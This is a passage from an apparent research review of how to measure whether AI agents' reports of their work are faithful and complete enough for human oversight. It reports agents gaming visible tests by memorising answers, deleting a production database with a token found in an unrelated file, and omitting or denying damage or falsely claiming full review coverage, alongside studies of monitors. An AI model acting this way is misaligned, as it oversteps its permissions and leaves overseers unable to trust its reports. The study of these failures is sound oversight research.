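A *held-out* metric, one that plays no part in training, works well if it can detect the particular shortcut the model has learned. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model to repair code and rewarded it for passing a visible set of tests. The model learned to write out those tests' answers as a table, so its pass rate approached 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden ones.

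A second faithfulness checker would not expose copying, because copied sentences really are supported by the source. Pham and colleagues' held-out checkers and human annotators both rated copied sentences as supported more often than self-written ones, so a second checker would have confirmed the improvement. Metrics also tend to share mistakes, as Mathur and colleagues found for translation, so the held-out checker should work differently from the one used in training.

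Measuring other properties is more useful here. Pham and colleagues discovered the shortcuts because they also tracked copying, length, refusals and correct answers. A developer may be tempted to add such measurements to the reward, but the copying penalty shows the danger of doing this one measurement at a time. *SUMONE* (2026), a method for summarizing an agent's history, rewards two things at once. It hides blocks of the history and tests how well the summary allows a model to reconstruct them. An LLM judge grades each reconstruction for precision, the share of its content that is correct, and for recall, the share of the original that it recovers:

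reward = average of (precision + recall) − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

A summary that says very little can't score well on this metric because its recall would be low. But the same judge gives both grades, so a mistake in the summary's favour could raise both.

Human labels are the strongest check if they are made on the new system's outputs, since labels on the old system's outputs can't reveal errors that only the new one makes. Roit and colleagues needed only 100 summaries per model to discover that careful raters gave 57% to a model that the metric scored at 95%. Human judgements can also be used to train the reward, as in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019). People rated the resulting summaries above those of two leading systems, even though the summaries' ROUGE scores were lower than those of most recent systems. Such a reward can also make summaries longer. Roit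 and colleagues compared their method with one that learned from human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The preference-trained model's summaries averaged 37 tokens, against 28 from ordinary supervised training and 27 from the entailment reward. By the entailment score, they were hardly more faithful than the supervised ones.

The last defence is to keep the score that overseers use out of training. That means keeping it out of the reward and not using it to filter training data, choose between versions of a model or revise a prompt until the result passes, since these also select on the score. In the small model above, choosing among four drafts did little harm but choosing among 300 did a lot, so rejecting one bad version is much safer than revising until the score is high.

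Training for faithfulness doubled the share of summaries that Roit and colleagues' raters accepted. Developers can do such training and still keep the audit score separate by training on one checker and auditing with another. They can also have people label a new random sample of reports after each round of training. Without those labels, an overseer can't tell whether a higher score came from better reports or from errors that the checker misses.

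## What a summary without false claims can leave out

A faithfulness metric checks the claims in a summary, so even a perfect one can't penalize a summary for leaving something out. Suppose an agent updates a settings file, adds a login page and runs 212 tests, all of which pass. It also deletes the production database, which customers are using. Its report reads "I updated the settings and added the login page. All 212 tests pass." All three claims are true, so the report gets a perfect score under both the all-claims rule and the average.

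Admitting the deletion wouldn't raise the score, because a report with three true claims out of three already scores as well as one with four out of four. With an imperfect metric, admitting it would tend to lower the score. If the metric wrongly flags 4% of true claims, independently of each other, a report with three true claims passes the all-claims rule 88% of the time and one with four passes 85% of the time. Training agents on such a score would slightly reward them for leaving out admissions like this one.

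*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes several cases of agents deleting production databases. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS hit a credential problem during a task on a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups.

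Kaya and colleagues also gave small open-weight models database tasks that contained hazards. When an agent caused damage, it gave no usable account of it in at least a fifth of trials, usually because it had used up its turns before writing a report. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damage. A faithfulness metric could catch the denials, but not the omissions or the missing reports. Agents can also leave out problems they have noticed. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026), agents voiced awareness of a security risk in 46 of 62 affected runs, but mentioned the issue in only 13 final reports.

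### The share of actions a report mentions

The obvious way to measure omission is to count how much of the log a report covers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. They matched each claim in the final report to at most one action in the log and calculated

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to / all actions in the log)

On average, a report left out 90.6% of the actions. Some of the matches between reports and actions came from the judge that failed validation, but the researchers argue that its leniency could only have made reports look more complete than they were.

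Their second measure, recoverability, tests how much of the log a reader could reconstruct. Claude Haiku 4.5 read only the report and listed the actions it implied, sorted into six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. The researchers compared the number of each type with the true number:

F1 = 2 × matching actions / (actions listed + actions in the log)

The mean F1 was 0.20 over 5,289 sessions.

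Both results are low partly because of how the measures work. The medians in SWE-chat are four claims per report and 59 actions per log. If each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims covers at most 7% of such a log, even if one claim, such as "I edited all three payment files", describes several actions. A model that inferred only four of the 59 actions, all correctly, would get an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13. A high F1 wouldn't mean much either, because it ignores which files the agent read or changed.

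Most omissions from a summary are appropriate. An agent may run ten searches and open twenty files before it makes one edit, and a report that listed every step would be as long as the log.

The raw share also can't separate harmless omissions from harmful ones, because it gives every action the same weight. Suppose one of 59 actions deletes a database. A report that mentions six edits but leaves out the deletion has an omission of 0.90, while a report that mentions only the deletion has an omission of 0.98. In the SWE-chat data, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands such as forced deletions of whole folders. If the reports had left out all of these and mentioned everything else, overall omission would have been 0.3%. The measure also barely distinguished sessions that needed correction, with omission only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers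 later changed or removed the agent's code.

A user who has seen an agent's plan may care more about departures from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). But part of this result comes from how they measured resemblance, which was by the longest series of action types that two records share in the same order. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every such series in the plan, so the report can't resemble the plan more than the log. It can do so only when the agent departs from the plan, so some of the correlation would appear even if agents never tried to hide a change of plan.

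### Files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues measured an omission that matters because it concerns work the user requested. The file reviews described earlier come from their benchmark, OverclaimBench. Its five tasks are planning a software team's next period of work, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing a cloud configuration and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the tasks. All the files for a task fit within each model's input limit, and the prompts asked agents to explain the scope of their review.

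A program determines coverage from the log, without a judge:

1. It finds the lines in each file that appear in no other file for the task.
2. It searches for those lines in the results of every tool call, including calls by sub-agents.
3. It counts a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears. A filename or a command to open the file isn't enough.

Checking only whether an agent touched every file is a lenient test, since 17.8% of the runs that passed it read less than half of the lines. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of all runs. An LLM judge compared the reports from these runs with the lists of untouched files and classified 80.4% of the reports as misleading, 52.8% because they made a false claim and 27.5% because they didn't mention the untouched files.

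The balance between false claims and silence varied greatly between models:

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim | Silence | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Each of the four models listed had 100 runs. Counting reports that said nothing about coverage, Grok-4.6 misled the user in 62 runs and Opus 5 in 36. A perfect faithfulness metric that checked only the reports' claims about coverage would flag 8 of Grok's reports and 36 of Opus's, making Grok look much more trustworthy.

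Agents that left gaps in coverage missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects, those that were silent about a gap missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

Requiring agents to delegate work to sub-agents increased coverage, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. The rates may be lower in ordinary work, because the researchers chose demanding collections of files after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Their method also needs a list of what the agent should have covered. A request to review specific files provides that list, but users don't give agents a list of the databases they shouldn't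 delete.

### Decisions the user had not approved

Another way to find out what matters is to look at users' later objections. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can find consequential decisions that an agent made by itself. Two of its parts involve code. In one, the monitor looks for requirements that the researchers deleted from a project's documentation. In the other, it looks for changes to a program's behaviour that the program's existing tests don't catch.

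The third part, FeedbackTrace, comes closest to an overseer's situation. It contains 100 SWE-chat sessions in which the user objected to an agent's decision, such as deleting saved data during a cleanup when the user wanted to keep it. The monitor receives the log up to the objection and has to name the decision the user most needed to confirm, citing one or two log entries as evidence.

Two LLM judges gave full marks for naming the same decision as the reference answer and half marks for partial overlap. Eight models had average scores between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1, and they cited at least one correct entry in 34% to 55% of sessions. For the three models also analysed by log length, the average share of sessions with a correct entry cited fell from 67% for the shortest third of logs to 42% for the longest third, which had a median length of about 86,000 tokens.

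These scores come from sessions in which there was always something to find. Sun and colleagues also gave three monitors 50 sessions with a decision that warranted disclosure and 50 without one. They repeated the test with a program that groups related log entries by task before the monitor reads them:

| Monitor | Original log: found | Original log: false alarms | Grouped log: found | Grouped log: false alarms |
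|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

With the original logs, Luna flagged nearly everything and the other two monitors were only slightly better than guessing. Grouping the entries helped, most of all for GLM-5.3. The monitors ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, so stronger models with more reasoning would probably do better.

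User objections are useful evidence that a decision mattered, because users have a stake in the work. But users object only to what they notice, so FeedbackTrace can't include decisions that stayed hidden from them. Some of its evidence comes from the agents' own messages, so it does include decisions that users could have read about but hadn't approved.

### Asking a judge what is missing

A simpler idea is to tell the faithfulness judge to look for omissions too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this on pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. Across eight versions of the judge, the note with an added or altered fact got the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, the range was 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

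Telling the judge to check for missing content mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they were complete. In its simplest yes-or-no form, the judge flagged 10% of notes with an omission and 9% of complete notes. With the added instruction, it flagged 40% and 32%. Checking each note against a list of the consultation's facts worked better but still missed most of the notes with an omission. Fu and colleagues found that models have more trouble noticing missing lines when fewer are missing. This is a problem for overseers because the omission that matters may be a single command.

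### Deciding what matters

Completeness can't be scored without deciding what matters. In general, a completeness score has the form

completeness = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the summary mentions event *i* and 0 if not, and *w*ᵢ is the event's importance to the reader. The raw share of actions is this formula with every weight set to 1, which is itself a poor choice of weights. Anthropic's reviewers could judge whether summaries were complete because the reviewers had a definite purpose, which was to decide whether harm had occurred.

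One option is to let the judge choose the weights. The instructions in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) define key information as the "points that a knowledgeable reader of the source would consider essential". This is flexible, but judges may have different readers in mind. In the clinical study, two models that graded the importance of the same details agreed at a kappa of 0.18. Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. People also have to settle such questions. For AgentMonBench, a model drafted labels for whether disclosing an agent's decision was required or merely worthwhile, and human reviewers changed 25 of the 100.

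Another option is to list in advance what a summary must cover. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) scores completeness by checking whether a summary covers the customer's problem, the support agent's promises and the solution. An overseer's list might include deletions, uses of credentials, work outside the requested scope and failed or skipped checks. Each item should be a separate requirement, because averaging them would have the same weakness as the average claim score. A report could omit a deletion and still get 0.75 for covering the other three items.

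It also helps to set the list before anyone writes the summary. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), assistants that had stored a profile of the user silently left out facts critical to the decision, at rates from 0.07 to 0.49 across five models. Setting an answer's required points before applying the profile restored much of the missing content, though any such list covers only what its writers foresaw.

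The list of what a summary should cover can also depend on the reader. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) proposes Persona Recall, in which a language model receives the source and a description of the reader, lists what that reader needs to know, and checks what share of the list the summary covers. This suits oversight, where a security engineer and a project manager need different things from the same log. But the model has to recognise the important events before it can list them, and the monitors in AgentMonBench often failed to do that.

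Cachola and colleagues also tested whether metrics respond to missing content by rebuilding summaries one sentence at a time. ROUGE and BLEU scores tended to fall as the summaries became more complete. An LLM judge with 7 billion parameters failed the test on every quality it rated. A 70-billion-parameter judge's scores rose, but unevenly. Twenty volunteers also ranked summaries written in answer to their own questions, and neither the traditional metrics nor the LLM judges agreed well with their rankings. Both judges were older open-weight models, so current models may do better.

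### Testing what a reader can do with a summary

The remaining proposals test how the summary affects a reader. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) detects misleading omissions in news previews by comparing what a reader would understand from the preview with what the full context conveys. A further step is to give the reader a task.

A toy experiment in 2026 used 48 invented languages to test how much a summary helps its reader. A strong model saw 100 example translations and wrote a short summary of the grammar, which a weaker model, Gemma-3-12B, used to translate 40 new phrases. With the best summary, written by Claude Opus 4.8 in 150 tokens, Gemma translated 43% correctly, about the same as the 40% it managed with all 100 examples. But a model can be good at a task without summarizing it usefully. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could translate 93% of the phrases itself, yet its best summary helped Gemma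 only about as much as 15 examples.

The best summary was also more useful than the complete rulebook the experimenters had used to build the language, because it put the rules in a form that Gemma could apply. Beyond a certain length, longer summaries made Gemma's translations worse but did not harm its judgments of whether a translation was correct. An overseer's work is closer to judging than to translating, so a somewhat longer summary may be safe.

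This test penalizes omissions, errors and confusing wording together, and nobody has to write a list of important facts. But how much each fact counts now depends on which questions are chosen. With 40 test phrases, a rule that affects only one of them can change the score by at most 2.5 percentage points. If an overseer's questions were all about the features an agent built, a report that left out the deleted database could again get full marks. The experimenters warn that a summary may not capture rare but important findings, and that the approach fails if the summarizing model is working against the overseer.

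If someone can name an event in advance, a program can search the log for it and a checker can test whether the summary mentions each match. The checker then has a specific fact to look for, as in the better method for clinical notes, instead of having to work out what is missing. This wouldn't create much work on logs like those in SWE-chat, where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's pattern for irreversible commands matched about once in every five sessions. But the agent at PocketOS destroyed the database by removing a storage volume through the hosting provider's interface, and a search for ordinary file-deletion commands would have missed it.

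## Which uses a score can support

A faithfulness score that misses omissions and some false claims can still be useful for some decisions. The table lists five uses and the evidence each needs.

| Use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Comparing summarizers | The metric's mistakes affect both summarizers equally, or human labels correct for the difference |
| Estimating an error rate | Human labels for a random sample of the same system's summaries |
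| Choosing what a person reads first | Flagged summaries contain errors much more often than the rest |
| Passing one summary unread | Summaries of this kind that pass rarely contain a serious error or omission |
| Supporting a claim that a system is safe | Checks of the logs themselves put a low limit on how often serious problems go unreported |

### Correcting an estimate with human labels

A metric that is wrong about many summaries can still help to estimate how often a system's summaries are unfaithful. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of human checks to measure how far off the metric is on average, then adds that difference to the metric's estimate:

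corrected rate = metric's rate on all summaries + (human rate in the sample − metric's rate in the sample)

As an invented example, suppose a metric flags 2,400 of an agent's 10,000 work reports (24%). Reviewers then compare another 200 randomly chosen reports with their logs:

| | Reviewers: unfaithful | Reviewers: faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric flags the report | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Metric passes the report | 26 | 124 | 150 |
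| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

The reviewers find 35% of the sample unfaithful and the metric flags 25%, so the metric's rate is 10 points too low. The corrected rate is 24% plus 10 points, or 34%.

The 95% margin of error is 0.8 points for the metric alone, 6.6 for the 200 human labels alone and 5.4 for the corrected estimate. Despite its small margin, the metric's range of 23% to 25% is probably far from the true rate. Getting a margin of 5.4 points from human labels alone would take almost 300 labels, so using the metric saved the reviewers nearly 100. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents a software library for the method, calls the equivalent number of human labels, here almost 300, the effective sample size.

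Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise in large samples than the older flag-rate formula that Godbole and Jia tried. In the example, the older formula gives 33% with a margin of 8 points, which is wider than the margin without the metric. Both methods need labels from the system being evaluated, so labels from last month's agent can't correct the estimate for an agent that has since been retrained.

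There is good evidence that the correction matters in practice. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the ranges calculated from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) used the method to compare translation systems. The ranges were meant to contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time, but with one LLM-based metric, the uncorrected ranges did so only about 30% of the time. The corrected ranges stayed close to 95% and were narrower than those from human scores alone.

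The share of human labels saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.5 saves about a quarter of them. Gao and colleagues also found that comparisons were nearly always more precise when both systems translated the same texts, so a developer comparing two summarizers should run both on the same logs. Their experiments covered only translation, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the task.

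### Choosing what to read first

Sorting claims for human review is probably the best use for current detectors. A reviewer who checked only the fifth of claims that FaithDetector flagged in its test would have found 87% of the unfaithful ones. Even a much weaker detector would be better than picking claims at random.

A team that reads only flagged summaries never learns what the metric misses. It should therefore read some of the others too, and weight the results to keep its estimate of the error rate unbiased. For example, if reviewers read half of the flagged summaries and one in fifty of the rest, chosen at random, they should count each unfaithful summary twice if the metric flagged it and fifty times if it did not. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) develops this idea by sending people more of the items a model is unsure about, and the estimate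 stays unbiased even if the model's confidence is misleading. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) found that dividing the items into groups and sampling each group at a suitable rate can make estimates much more precise.

### What a pass is worth

None of these corrections improves the verdict on an individual summary. In the invented example, 26 of the 150 reports that passed were unfaithful. The correction adds 10 points to the overall rate but doesn't show which 26, so an overseer reading a report that passed still faces a 17% chance that it is unfaithful.

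FaithDetector does better than that. Of the claims it passed, 3.3% were unfaithful. If errors were independent, a report with six claims, about the average in the test, would contain at least one unfaithful claim 18% of the time after passing in full:

1 − 0.967⁶ ≈ 0.18

For ten claims, the figure is 29%. These figures also depend on how common unfaithful claims are to begin with. The table assumes that the detector's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same:

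| Unfaithful claims, of all claims | Unfaithful claims, of those passed | Six-claim reports with an error after passing | Ten-claim reports with an error after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 4% | 7% |
| 20.5% (as in the test) | 3.3% | 18% | 29% |
| 40% | 8.2% | 40% | 57% |

A pass therefore means less for an agent that often misreports its work.

Errors cluster in practice, which lowers these figures. If the unfaithful claims in the test had been spread at random, only about a quarter of six-claim reports would have had none, but Yang and colleagues found none in 63% of their 435 reports. A report with several unfaithful claims is also unlikely to pass, because the detector would have to miss all of them.

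The size of this effect depends on which claims the detector misses. If it misses each unfaithful claim 13% of the time, independently of the others, about nine of the 162 unfaithful reports would pass, and about 3% of the reports that passed would be unfaithful. But if nearly every missed claim was the only unfaithful one in its report, that share would be close to 20%. Yang and colleagues don't report results for whole reports, so either is possible.

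A 3% risk may be acceptable for a report on a small change that is easy to undo. It is harder to accept for a report that a security fix is live. For those reports, Yang and colleagues advise reviewers to confirm that the evidence covers the right environment and version. None of these figures counts omissions.

### Supporting a claim of safety

A claim that an agent is safe is about what the agent did, not how it reported its work, so the evidence has to come from the logs or from the state of the systems the agent could change.

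If reviewers read *n* randomly chosen logs and find no serious unreported problem, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of such problems is below about 3/*n*. Reading 300 logs gives a limit of 1%, which still allows 100 such problems in 10,000 runs. If a log of 200,000 tokens takes ten hours to read, 300 logs take 3,000 hours. A faithfulness metric can't reduce the reading needed by much, because its scores have little relation to omissions. The sample also has to come from the current system, and the developers must not have trained the system on the score.

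A high average score can still be minor evidence in such an argument, because it suggests that overseers are reading few false statements in the reports.

### Links, programs and spot checks

Another way to help an overseer is to put the evidence next to each claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that ran a code checker and kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean," but later validation found an error. If the report had shown that line beside the claim, a reader could have seen that it showed only that the check had finished, not that the files had no errors.

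Links make checking faster and leave the judgement to the reader. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while source citations were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. But readers may also take a link as proof. *HoT* (2025), which highlights the facts behind a model's answer, raises this concern and tests whether a second model could warn readers by rating the highlights. The second model gave high confidence to 79.2% of the highlights in correct answers and 73.0% of those in wrong answers. Low ratings were more informative, since they went to 6.0% of the highlights in correct answers and 13.8% of those in wrong answers. Links also can't help readers find an action that the report never mentions.

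A program can settle some claims without a language model. To check "All tests pass", it can find the last edit in the log, look for a later test run and read the result. It can check "I read every file" by comparing a list of files with what the agent's tools returned, much as Smyth and colleagues measured coverage. The program gives the same answer every time, and confident wording in the report doesn't affect it.

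But a program checks only what somebody wrote it to check. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to give every version of a database table the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." The code skipped the indexes for tables that already had the new type of key, and neither test covered that case. A program that looked for passing tests would have accepted the report.

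Human spot checks are the slowest of these methods, but they can find omissions and kinds of error that nobody listed in advance. They work best if the reviewer reads the log before seeing the score, which could otherwise influence the reviewer's label. These labels can also correct the metric's estimated error rate if the reviewers chose the logs at random.

### How a score affects the person who sees it

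*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that works in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket, so it made up an estimate. Only three participants noticed.

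The second study tried three shorter ways of presenting the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave an acceptable verdict 39% of the time with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only suggestive. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

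The new interface in the third study combined the checklist with the full record and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with it and 35 of 48 with the old one. They also spotted errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero.

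Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The researchers had added the marks by hand based on the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly said it was met. A high faithfulness score next to a summary could similarly reassure people.

The most direct evidence comes from Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles, about 30% of which were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had another model's explanation of whether the answer was correct. The last row of the table follows from the published averages:

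| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, because people with the AI explanation accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. They did far worse on the last row, which matters most to an overseer.

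A good metric should mislead people less often than this model did, because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its responses sometimes included objections. The experiment therefore mostly shows how people respond when an automatic check is wrong. The participants also had no stake in the results, so professional reviewers might be more careful.

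Even labels that contain no information can affect people's judgments. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer, in most cases with a randomly assigned sign of high or low confidence. People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.77 out of 5 with a high-confidence sign and 3.62 with a low-confidence one. They rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so the random sign affected ratings about as much as actual correctness did, though both effects were small. In a separate interview, one person took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified its answer.

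Showing people factuality scores can raise or lower their trust in a model. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), all six ways of displaying the scores raised average trust. But participants who had first rated the response as accurate trusted the model less after seeing the scores, particularly when the scores applied to individual phrases.

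None of these experiments gave overseers a faithfulness score for an agent's report, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown. The results favour a display that shows flagged claims with the relevant log entries and does not mark the rest as approved. This would keep the detector's most useful output and avoid reassuring people about claims that nobody has checked.

### When the alternative is no check

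Without a metric, people often still wouldn't read the log carefully. Some of the developers that Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed skimmed summaries and treated passing tests as proof that code was correct. Some also trusted an agent more when they knew less about the subject. One said of an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident if the results were similar.

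Even a mediocre detector is a large improvement on these habits. If people open a quarter of the logs and catch three quarters of the false claims in them, about the same share as the participants with the full article caught, they catch 19% of all false claims. Given the plain request, GPT-6 Astra caught 60%, so reviewers who opened only the logs it flagged would catch about three times as many.

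The same calculation gives a different result for omissions. People who open a quarter of the logs have some chance of noticing that the report left out a deleted database. If they stop opening logs because the scores are high, they lose that chance, and the detector doesn't replace it. A team that introduces a metric can guard against this by having people read a fixed number of randomly chosen logs, whatever the scores are.
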